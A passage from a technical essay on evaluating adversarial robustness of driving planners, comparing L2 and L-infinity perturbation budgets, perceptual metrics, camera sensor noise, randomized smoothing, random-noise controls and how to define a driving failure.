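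Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, build the correction into the budget. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames, which a driving system can use to tell what is moving. Their attack perturbs both frames under the limit

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ · √(2IC),

where I is the number of pixels in a frame, C the number of channels, and the 2 counts the frames. The expression under the root is simply the total number of values, so ε₂ is the RMS change. A setting of 0.01 means 1% of the colour range at any resolution. Evaluators of planners could state L2 budgets in the same way.

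### Rounding, resizing and several cameras

PGD works with fractions of an intensity level, but an 8-bit image holds only whole levels. An L-infinity attack tends to push many values to the limit, and when that limit is a whole number, such as eight levels, much of the perturbation survives rounding. Rounding may remove an L2 perturbation entirely. At full HD, for example, an L2 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over the frame changes each value by 0.3 levels, which rounds to zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding could instead change 9% of the values by one full level each within the same L2 budget.

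Rounding can erase L-infinity attacks too. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures, within a budget of 8/255. They saved every result as an 8-bit image and checked it again. Rounding erased the entire perturbation in 7,042 of the 120,000 attacked images. An evaluator who tests the planner on unrounded pixel values may count successes that no image file could reproduce.

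An L2 budget also depends on whether the evaluator adds the noise before or after the software resizes the frame. For Alpamayo 1.5, an L2 norm of 78 on the camera frame gives the same RMS change as about 23 on the network's input. Noise that represents a disturbance at the camera belongs on the full frame, with the resizing included in the gradient calculation. Noise meant to test only the network can be added to the resized image. Some resizing software keeps one pixel from each block instead of averaging the block, which lets an L2 attacker use the whole budget on the pixels that are kept.

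A related mistake is to apply the perturbation budget after normalisation. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, often about 0.225. A budget of 8/255 applied after this step allows a change of only 1.8 levels in the original image.

Planners usually take several images at once. This doesn't affect an L-infinity budget, because each value has its own limit, but an L2 budget can apply to each image separately or to all of them together. If every value in AXE's eleven images changes by eight levels, the joint L2 norm is about 65. With a joint budget of 65, an attacker could instead change only one camera image, by an RMS of 27 levels. A separate budget of 19.7 per image limits the RMS change in each image to eight levels.

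AXE also uses earlier frames, which raise a problem under either norm. A test that recalculates the noise on those frames at every step lets the attacker change images the planner has already received. In a running vehicle, a frame should keep the noise it had when it arrived.

### Neither norm measures visibility

It is easy to find visible perturbations with a small norm and barely noticeable ones with a large norm, although papers often describe small-norm perturbations as imperceptible. For example, if the barely noticeable one-pixel shift mentioned earlier is applied to a white lane marking of level 230 on a road of level 120, values along both edges of the marking change by 110 levels, almost fourteen times a budget of eight. If the marking is 500 pixels tall, its two edges alone give an L2 norm of about 24, and eleven such markings would use up the full-HD budget of 78.

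In smooth areas, by contrast, people notice very small changes. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) compares two perturbations of one photograph. The first changes no pixel by more than four levels, yet it is visible in flat regions such as sea or sky. The second uses a model of human vision to hide changes in textured areas. It reaches 23 levels but is much harder to see. It also has the larger L2 norm, as the reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to RMS changes of about 4.9 levels for the second perturbation and 3.9 for the first. The less visible perturbation is therefore larger under both norms.

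*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports results for the same method on 10,000 images. The largest change in each image averaged 14.5 levels, and the changes were very hard to notice even in flat areas. A driving image contains a lot of sky and smooth road, so noise of a few levels may be easier to see there than in a cluttered photograph.

Researchers who want to estimate visibility commonly use two other measures. The older one, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images x and y through small windows at the same position:

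SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)).

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM averaged over all windows is 1 for identical images and falls as they become less similar. Noise lowers SSIM most where the original has little variance, which fits the observation about sea and sky.

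Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a trained network extracts from the images. As *GreedyPixel* (2025) defines it,

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ cₗ ‖φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(y)ₚ‖₂²,

where φₗ(x)ₚ is the normalised list of features at position p in layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and cₗ is a weight fitted to human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean a greater difference.

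Khanmohammadi and colleagues used both measures to put their budget of 8/255 in context:

| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attack within 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Saving as a JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The attack changed a picture about as much as a trivial crop and eleven times as much as light compression, as measured by LPIPS. The crop scores far worse than the attack on SSIM, mainly because SSIM compares windows at fixed positions and the crop moves everything slightly. SSIM is therefore a poor guide to whether people would notice the crop.

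The LPIPS of individual attacked images also varied widely around the averages, reaching as high as 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that some of the perturbations were perceptible on close inspection, and they do not claim that the perturbations are invisible. Their pictures came from question-answering benchmarks, so the figures are only a rough guide to driving images.

LPIPS also has weaknesses. *Active Image Indexing* found that at such small distortions it was worse than hand-built models of vision at capturing how texture and brightness hide a change. It is also a neural network, so an attacker can manipulate its output. *R-LPIPS* (2023) showed that perturbations of at most 0.05, about 13 levels, can produce large LPIPS values for pairs of images with the same content. "Small and bounded" is therefore a safer description of 8/255 than "imperceptible".

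### Studies that ran both norms

The inequality between the norms largely determines which attack is stronger, even without experiments. If both budgets are the same number, every perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the L-infinity limit, so the best L2 attack is no stronger than the best L-infinity attack. If the L2 budget is √d times larger, so that the RMS limits match, the inclusion is reversed and the best L2 attack is at least as strong. Experiments can show how large the gap is, but only if the paper states the budgets clearly.

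*RobustE2E* (2024) provides the most direct comparison on planners. It used PGD in the L1 (sum of absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity norms to attack UniAD and ST-P3, two end-to-end planners that take six camera images. Averaged over all the attacks tested, the error of UniAD's planned path rose from 1.08 to 1.72 metres and that of ST-P3's from 1.58 to 2.88 metres. The paper also calls this path error an "L2 error", but it is the distance between the planned and recorded paths and does not measure the size of the perturbation.

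They found L2 PGD the weakest attack, but they set the limit to 0.2 in every norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity attacker may change every value by 51 levels, which anyone would see. The L2 attacker could use up its budget by changing one channel of one pixel by 51 levels. For a 1600 × 900 pixel frame, the size of the recordings used, the L-infinity limit allows a perturbation with an L2 norm about 2,000 times the L2 limit.

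The researchers attribute the ranking to the much larger overall change that the L-infinity limit allows. Surprisingly, the L1 and L2 attacks did about as much damage as a single full-sized sign step. That is hard to explain if their budgets were really so small, so the software may have scaled them. The ranking is not evidence that planners resist L2 perturbations particularly well.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Vierling and Kumar, 2024) tested two networks, UNet and LinkNet, that label every pixel of an off-road scene as track, grass, tree and so on. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. Both networks scored 0.69 on clean validation images. L2 PGD lowered UNet's score to 0.48 and LinkNet's to 0.60, while L-infinity PGD lowered UNet's to 0.39 and LinkNet's to 0.58.

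Deoli and colleagues list a budget of 10 for both norms. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 10 allows any change to the image, and if they range from 0 to 255, an L2 budget of 10 is extremely small. They also describe L2 attacks as a constrained form of L-infinity attacks, which is true only because the two budgets are equal.

A much larger comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), covers 76 segmentation models, some trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities. After 20 attack steps at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, so the test could not show which were more robust. L2 attacks left larger differences between the models, and those that were more accurate on clean images tended to be more robust to these attacks.

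This result may reflect the size of the perturbation rather than an advantage of L2. The paper gives the L2 budget as 64 in one place and 8/255 in others, with a step size of 0.1. If each step had an L2 length of 0.1, twenty steps could cover a distance of at most 2. On a 512 × 512 image, that is an RMS change of about 0.6 levels, which is far smaller than eight levels. A smaller L-infinity budget might also have separated the models, but it would have to be very small. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked one segmentation model with 20 steps of PGD, a budget of just two levels reduced its overlap score to 4.2%.

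Schmalfuss and colleagues made the fairest comparison of the L2 and L-infinity norms, because they plotted each attack against the RMS change it actually used. They tried to make five optical-flow networks report that nothing was moving in frames from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car. The L2 attack came closer to this target than the L-infinity attack at every size and on every network. At an RMS change of 5% of the colour range, or 13 levels, the L2 attack could erase the predicted motion.

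The L2 attack's advantage agrees with the inequality, but it may also reflect the L2 attack's more powerful optimisation method. The L-infinity attack took ten fixed sign steps and stopped when it reached its limit. No published test on a planner seems to have matched both the RMS change and the optimiser, so nobody knows how much an L2 attacker gains against a planner by concentrating the changes in fewer pixels.

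### When each norm is the better choice

L-infinity is the better default for a digital test of a planner. The limit has the same meaning at every resolution and for any number of cameras, it can be set in whole intensity levels, and it prevents the attacker from painting a bright object into the scene. It also allows comparison with earlier work, including the attack by Bouzidi and colleagues.

L2 is better when the total amount of change matters. Engineers describe sensor noise by its standard deviation, which they can compare directly with an RMS change. L2 also helps find the parts of a scene that a planner depends on, because the attack puts its largest changes there. If an L2 attack on the van scene mainly changes the van's brake lights, the planner probably depends on them, which uniform noise would have hidden.

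Some black-box attacks also have a natural L2 limit. One is SimBA, which *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes in its comparison. The attacker repeatedly tries a small change of fixed size and keeps it if the model's output gets worse. Each change is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so after T steps of size s the L2 norm of the total change is at most s√T.

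An evaluator can also impose both limits. With an RMS limit of eight levels and a cap of 16 levels on any single change, the attacker must spread the full L2 budget across at least a quarter of the frame, which rules out the white block but still allows some concentration of the changes. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) applies such caps to L1 attacks on an image classifier. For one attack, a cap of four levels reduced the median LPIPS by about 68%, though the paper does not equate a lower LPIPS with invisibility to people.

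Dark scenes need a separate check under either norm. Suppose a pedestrian at night is only six levels brighter than the background and fills 45 × 100 pixels. An L-infinity budget of eight levels allows the attacker to erase the figure completely. An L2 budget of 3.0 does too, since the erasure has an L2 norm of 2.7, even though the RMS change over a full-HD frame is only 0.3 levels. A planner that then drives on is not misreading the image, which no longer contains a pedestrian. The evaluator should look at the altered frame before counting such a case as a failure of robustness.

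## Setting the size of the budget against sensor noise

Papers on driving commonly set the budget at an L-infinity limit of eight levels or fewer. That range comes from research on classifying photographs, and the usual justification is that people will not notice the change. Comparing the budget with the noise that every camera adds may be a better justification, but it is weaker than it seems because random noise and calculated noise of the same size have very different effects.

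### Where 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 come from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, with limits from 2 to 128 levels. Even at the smallest limits, a single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy. They used 16 levels or fewer in their remaining experiments because people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all. Their other reason was that the attacks already succeed often at that size, which is convenient for the experimenter but has no bearing on realism.

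A competition that Google Brain ran in 2017 then spread the numbers. Its software split the images into batches of 100 and randomly gave each batch a limit of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). A later contest allowed any whole number of pixel levels from 4 to 16, to keep the changes imperceptible (*CAAD 2018*, 2018). *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) used 16/255 and explained it only as the competition's bound.

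The limit of eight levels probably comes mainly from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, who used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures. They wanted the budget to contain only images that look alike and called for future work on better definitions of visual similarity, but researchers kept the number. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses 8/255 for L-infinity attacks and 0.5 for L2 attacks on the same pictures. A full-HD frame has 2,025 times as many channel values as a CIFAR-10 picture.

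Opinions also differ on how large a change must be before people can see it. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats 16 levels as barely detectable on CIFAR-10 and anything larger as visible. The earlier comparison of two altered photographs showed that a change of four levels can be visible in a photograph with smooth sky or sea.

### The budgets in driving papers

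Driving researchers adopted both the numbers and the reason for them. Bouzidi and colleagues describe ε as an imperceptibility budget and set it to eight levels. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses two and five levels for the same reason. They attacked three networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and acceleration, searching for one pattern that works on every frame of a driving video. In one example, a change of at most two levels moved the predicted steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) varies the limit from zero to eight levels.

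Some published limits look like pixel budgets but apply to something else. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds noise to the features that pass between a planner's internal modules. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) use one network to compress the image into a code and another to rebuild the image from it. Their limit of 0.03 applies to changes made between the two networks. This value is close to 8/255, but it does not directly limit how much any pixel can change.

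| Work | What the limit applies to | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Front camera image | 8 levels | Imperceptible |
| Zhang and colleagues | One pattern for a whole video | 2 and 5 levels | Imperceptible |
| *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* | Camera images for object detectors | 0 to 8 levels | Compares a range of sizes |
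| Zeng and colleagues | The compressed code of an image | 0.03 in the code's own units | Imperceptible |
| *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* | Features inside the planner, during training | 0.1 to 0.8 in feature units | Gave the best training results |

Zeng and colleagues measured the visibility of their attack with LPIPS, a learned similarity measure on which lower values mean more alike. Their attack scored better than the PGD attack they compared it with, averaging 0.074 on daytime images for one driving model and 0.141 on ordinary scenes for another. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured 0.067 for a plain attack within 8/255. The images were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attack designed to be imperceptible may be no harder to see than a plain attack within that budget.

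### Three ways to defend a number

An evaluator who claims that people cannot see a perturbation should test this with human observers, using driving images on a normal screen.

A budget justified by what a particular attacker could do must depend on that attacker's capabilities. The ability to rewrite the camera feed does not imply a limit of eight levels or any other number.

An evaluator could also justify a perturbation budget by arguing that it is no larger than sensor noise, though this justification does not appear in the table. The argument is appealing because sensor noise constantly changes pixel values by small amounts, and a planner that cannot cope with such changes is not fit for the road. To use this argument, the evaluator has to know how large the noise is at the point where the attack adds its perturbation.

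### The noise a camera adds

Two photographs of a motionless scene taken with the same camera differ slightly, and in a well-lit scene most of the difference is shot noise. Photons arrive at random, and each pixel converts some of them into electrons and measures the charge. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the number varies with a standard deviation of √N. That is about 100 electrons (1%) for a pixel that averages 10,000, and about 10 electrons (10%) for one that averages 100. Dark areas therefore have less noise in absolute terms but much more relative to their brightness.

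The electronics that measure the charge add read noise, typically a few electrons per pixel in a modern sensor, regardless of brightness. Read noise matters mainly in the dark, where each pixel collects few electrons.

Fixed-pattern noise comes from small differences between pixels. Some are more sensitive than others, and some give a signal even in complete darkness. The pattern is nearly the same in every frame, but heat makes the dark signal stronger, which is a concern for a camera behind a windscreen in the sun.

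Finally, quantisation rounds each value to a whole number. Rounding to whole levels causes an error of at most half a level, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29 levels. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

σ² = σ²(shot) + σ²(read) + σ²(fixed) + σ²(quantisation).

Suppose white, level 255, corresponds to W electrons and the response is linear, so that half the electrons give half the level. A pixel at level L then collects W·L/255 electrons. Taking the square root and converting back to levels gives

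shot noise in levels = √(255 · L / W).

At night the camera amplifies the signal. With 16 times the gain, a pixel reaches white with a sixteenth of the electrons, and the noise, measured in pixel levels, is four times as large.

| Pixel | Level | Noise if white is 10,000 electrons | Noise if white is 625 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 255 | 2.6 levels | 10.2 levels |
| Grey road | 120 | 1.7 levels | 7.0 levels |
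| Deep shadow | 12 | 0.6 levels | 2.2 levels |

Read noise of three electrons would add less than 0.1 levels in the first case and 1.2 levels in the second.

These figures are illustrative, and real sensors vary widely in how many electrons their pixels hold. An evaluator can measure the noise of the actual camera by recording a hundred frames of an evenly lit, motionless card. Each pixel's variation over time gives the random noise. The differences between the pixels' averages give the fixed-pattern noise, though they also include any unevenness in the lighting. The measurement should cover the gain settings the camera uses at night.

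### What image processing does to the noise

The planner receives a processed image rather than the sensor's raw values. In a typical colour camera, each pixel measures only one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. This spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours, so the noise in different values of the finished image is no longer independent.

Denoising software averages values that should be alike. Averaging k independent values divides the noise by √k, so averaging nine neighbouring pixels would reduce noise of 10.2 levels to 3.4. The remaining noise looks more like soft blotches. Averaging over several frames reduces shot noise and read noise in the same way but does not remove the fixed pattern.

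Tone mapping brightens the dark parts of the image, and it multiplies the noise at each brightness by the slope of its curve. A common curve is

output = 255 · (L/255)^(1/2.2).

The curve lifts a shadow at level 12 to about level 64 and multiplies the noise there by 2.4, but multiplies the noise at white by only 0.45. After the curve, the high-gain shot noise in the table becomes 4.6 levels at white, 4.8 on the road and 5.3 in the shadow. In bright light, it is 1.2 or 1.3 levels everywhere. The finished image in this example therefore has roughly one level of noise by day and five at night. Automotive cameras often combine a long and a short exposure to handle tunnels and headlights, and the noise can jump where the software switches between them.

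Many public driving datasets store their images as JPEG files. JPEG compression discards faint, fine detail, including much of the sensor noise, and introduces errors of its own. The "clean" images in a benchmark built on these datasets therefore already contain the remaining sensor noise and compression errors, and the attack adds its perturbation to both.

Shrinking the frame also reduces noise by averaging pixels. In the Alpamayo 1.5 example, about eleven camera pixels become one input pixel, which would reduce independent noise of five levels to about 1.5. The real reduction is likely to be smaller because neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. An evaluator who perturbs the network's input by eight levels should compare that with the noise remaining in the input, not with the noise at the sensor.

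Evaluators can also be misled by comparing a maximum with a standard deviation. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of the 6.2 million deviations in a full-HD frame is typically about 5.2 standard deviations, so noise with a standard deviation of only 1.5 levels has an L-infinity norm of about eight. An attack that uses the whole L-infinity budget of eight levels changes every value by eight, so its RMS change is more than five times that of the noise. The same camera would seem to justify a budget of eight levels or of 1.5, depending on whether the evaluator compares maximums or RMS values. The RMS comparison is fairer because it accounts for all the values, not just the most extreme one.

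### Why equal amplitude does not mean equal effect

Matching the RMS change doesn't account for the direction of the noise. In the earlier weighted sum over an AXE image, a calculated perturbation had more than 600 times the effect of a random one of the same size. This factor is √d, because with d weights of equal size c, changes of ε in the harmful direction shift the sum by dcε, while changes of ε in random directions typically shift it by only √d · cε.

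At full HD, √d is about 2,494, so random noise would need an amplitude of roughly 20,000 levels for its typical effect to match that of a calculated perturbation of eight levels, but pixel values only go up to 255. The chance that a random direction produces even 1% of the worst-case shift is also less than one in 10¹³⁰.

Under an L-infinity budget, uneven weights reduce this factor to √d multiplied by the spread ratio from the previous section, ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂). In the example where 1% of an AXE image's values carry all the weight, the factor falls from 627 to 63. Under an L2 budget, the factor is about √d whatever the weights are.

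Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to networks that are not weighted sums. They compared the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a classifier's label with the amount of noise needed in a random direction. If the boundary between the labels is flat enough near the image, the random noise has to be about √d times as large. They also found that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen patterns, but combines them in the most damaging way, needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one.

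Their experiments tested four networks, two for small pictures and two for ordinary photographs, on 1,000 images each. They varied m from d down to d/100 and divided the measured ratio by √(d/m). The averages lay between 1.00 and 1.10, so the formula was accurate to within about 10%. For purely random noise they show only one example, an image of a cauliflower that the network relabelled as an artichoke. There √d was about 400, and the noise needed to change the label was clearly visible. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived the same √d scaling for two common models of random noise and found that it predicted the behaviour of image classifiers well.

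The mixed case matters for physical attacks. With m at 1% of d, the attacker loses almost all freedom to choose the pattern but needs a perturbation only ten times the smallest. Suppose a projector can control a coarse grid of 48 × 27 coloured patches over a full-HD frame. Each patch covers 1,600 pixels, so the factor is √1600 = 40 instead of 2,494. The theorem assumes random patterns, which coarse patches are not, but Fawzi and colleagues also tried a structured set. They changed a network's label by adding faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

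A planner that selects from a list of trajectories is formally a classifier whose labels are the trajectories, so the theorem can apply to it. Even for a linear scorer with 8,192 candidates at full HD, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues implies that, with 95% probability, a perturbation in a random direction must be at least about 430 times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the selected trajectory. However, many candidates are almost identical, and switching between them is harmless. Safety depends on the smallest perturbation that makes the planner select an unsafe trajectory, which may be much larger than the smallest one that changes the selection.

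### From failures in random noise to the nearest adversarial failure

The relation also works in the other direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a model that handles a clean image correctly but fails on a fraction μ of copies with added Gaussian noise, meaning independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ on every value. Suppose the failures fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest failure is then

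distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% it is −2.33.

With σ = 8/255 and a failure rate of 1%, the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.073. At full HD, the noise has a length of about 78, more than a thousand times as much. If the weights were all equal, an attacker could cover the distance to the failure by changing about 46,000 of the 6.2 million values by one level each. For a given σ and failure rate, higher resolution increases the length of the noise but not the distance to the nearest failure.

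Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level at which the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The model that deviated most had been trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

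For an individual image, the distance to an error can differ considerably from the formula's prediction. One network mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. A PGD search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle error. The formula is therefore a useful estimate but not a safe lower limit.

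A related theorem does not need the half-space assumption and bounds the distance to the nearest failure from a typical noisy image instead of the clean one. For any model, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. This version may suit driving better because a camera never delivers a noise-free image, although real camera noise is only approximately Gaussian.

Suppose a planner is tested on the same night scene with noise of five pixel levels and fails on one frame in a million, or about once every 28 hours at ten frames a second. By the theorem, half of the frames lie within 0.093 of a failure, which at full HD is an RMS change of less than a hundredth of a level. A planner could therefore pass a long test with random noise and still fail under a tiny calculated perturbation.

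Ford and colleagues conclude that small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because they follow from the errors that models ordinarily make on noisy images. The attack is still useful to a developer when the error rate is low, because it can find in 20 steps a failure that random testing might take a million frames to find. That failure deserves attention only if something other than an attacker could produce similar images.

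### Turning the relation into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same mathematics to prove that a model is robust. Their method builds a new, "smoothed" model from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the original model on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the original model gives that answer with probability at least p₁ and any other answer with probability at most p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

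R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the smoothed model's answer. With only two possible answers, R equals σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula with a failure rate of 1 − p₁. The guarantee needs no assumption about flat boundaries, but it applies to the smoothed model and not to the original.

A planner that brakes in 99% of copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of σ = 8/255 would have a guaranteed L2 radius of 0.073. In a full HD image, a perturbation of that size is an RMS change of 0.0075 pixel levels. The radius would have to be 78 to cover every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of eight levels.

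More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to read. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

| Guaranteed L2 radius | Noise σ, in levels | Correct with the guarantee | Correct without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 128 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 128 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 255 | 12% | 44% |

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all give the same answer, the method can guarantee a radius of only about 4σ. A radius of 78 would therefore require a σ about 20 times the whole intensity scale.

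Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because a viewer or network can average over more pixels. If the tolerable noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels, the radius of 3.0 on a 224 × 224 photograph becomes about 19 at full HD, or an RMS change of two levels. This argument works when the higher resolution shows the same object with more pixels. But driving cameras use much of their resolution to see farther, and a distant pedestrian still covers only a small block of pixels, which heavy noise would hide.

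Smoothing is also slow. Calculating the guarantee for one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Returning an answer without the guarantee took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the method gave no answer for 12% of the images. A vehicle would need a safe response for such frames. If a planner has thousands of similar candidates, noise may also spread its choices over many of them and leave none with a high probability. A developer could group the candidates into manoeuvres, such as braking and driving on, and smooth the choice between the groups.

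Smoothing with Gaussian noise can certify robustness only within an L2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and several negative results on smoothing. For the budgets in the driving table, attacks remain the practical test, although a failed attack doesn't prove that the planner is robust.

### What a comparison with sensor noise supports

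If the camera's noise has an RMS of five levels at night, a planner should drive safely under random noise with the same RMS. An evaluator can test this without an attack. Comparing the attack budget with sensor noise supports this requirement, but it does not show that the camera will produce the attack's pattern, and in practice it will not.

A perturbation can be similar in size to the sensor noise at each pixel and still be detectable in principle. Software that knew the pattern could combine the evidence from every pixel, and the strength of that evidence is ‖δ‖₂/σ, the perturbation's L2 norm divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a perturbation of eight levels at full HD in Gaussian noise of five levels, this is about 4,000 standard deviations. A real defender does not know the pattern in advance, so the figure is a theoretical limit, not the performance of a working detector.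 But a perturbation that is statistically lost in the noise must have a total L2 norm of only a few σ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 0.1, while the perturbation in this example has a norm of 78.

Sensor noise is still useful for choosing which budgets to report. Its RMS values, measured by day and at night, give the evaluator two reference points that are meaningful for the camera being tested. The evaluator can also report a result at 8/255 for comparison with other papers.

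Any such result also needs a control run on the same scenes with random noise of the same size. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the planner failed because of the direction of the perturbation or because it is sensitive to noise in general. In their main comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues test their attack against three other gradient-based attacks. This shows that the attack's objective matters, but not how much harm random noise would do.

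The random-noise control has to match the attack in both its largest pixel change and its RMS. Uniform random values between −8 and 8 have an RMS of only 4.6 levels, while an attack that uses its full budget has an RMS of 8. Setting each change to +8 or −8 at random matches both norms. If the attack leaves part of its budget unused, the evaluator can shuffle the attack's changes among the pixels. The control should also use the same camera images, clipping and rounding as the attack.

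| Type of noise | What it has in common with the attack | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| +8 or −8 at random for each value | Both norms, if the attack uses its full budget | Texture and direction |
| The attack's own changes, shuffled | The exact size of every change | Texture and direction |
| A perturbation computed for another scene | Size and texture | The calculation for this scene |
| Simulated camera noise | Nothing by design, but it is realistic | Direction, and usually size |

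One draw per scene is too few for a fair comparison with an attack, which searches repeatedly for a bad result. With a hundred draws per scene, the evaluator can report both the average and the worst result. If the planner fails on none of them, its true failure rate for that scene is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Failures in the control point to a problem with ordinary noise, which the developer should fix before addressing attacks.

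The control can also reveal a weak attack. The evaluator raises the standard deviation σ of the random noise until the planner fails in 1% of the draws, then multiplies σ by 2.33 to get a rough prediction of the L2 distance to the nearest failure. If an L2 attack finds no failure even at many times that distance, the attack is probably not working, perhaps because something in the planner's software blocks the gradients it needs. Ford and colleagues found that tests with random noise could distinguish defences that improved a model from those that only made its gradients vanish.

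## Deciding what counts as a driving failure

An evaluator needs a rule for deciding when the planner has failed, both under attack and in the random-noise control. Some published studies count objects that the software no longer detects, others measure how far the planned path moves, and a few let the car drive and count crashes. The same attack can look severe by one of these measures and harmless by another.

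### From a missed object to a collision

| Measure | A large change | Why the car may still drive safely |
|---|---|---|
| Detection error | The detector misses a stop sign in half the frames | The software remembers the sign from the other frames |
| Trajectory shift | The planned path moves by three metres on average | The car is only driving more slowly |
| Violation in the planned path | The path runs into a parked van | The planner replaces the path a tenth of a second later |
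| Collision or road departure while driving | The car hits the van | It has already failed |

Trajectory shift is usually the average distance between the old and new planned positions at the same moments. Suppose a planner intends to drive at 15 metres per second and gives a position every half second for four seconds. If an attack makes it plan 13.5 metres per second instead, the average shift is 3.4 metres, but the slower speed does no harm on an empty road. If the attack instead makes the path drift steadily sideways by one metre over the four seconds, the average shift is only 0.56 metres, but a car 1.9 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line, because it has 0.8 metres to spare on each side.

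Distance from a recorded human path has the same weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this distance for seven planners with their scores in a driving simulator. The two were not significantly related (rank correlation −0.36). UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

### Why the car still stopped at the altered stop signs

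In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on object detectors make a car break traffic rules. They tested four detectors against RP2 and two other published attacks that hide stop signs. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them on a road from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range.

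They then moved to a simulator with a complete driving system. Whenever the simulated car approached a stop sign, the software randomly discarded detections at the rate measured on the road for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows each object across frames, and then to a planner and a controller. The car made ten runs in each setting, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

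The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distance ranges, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign. The attacks worked best at long range, and the car only has to recognise the sign before it reaches its braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames.

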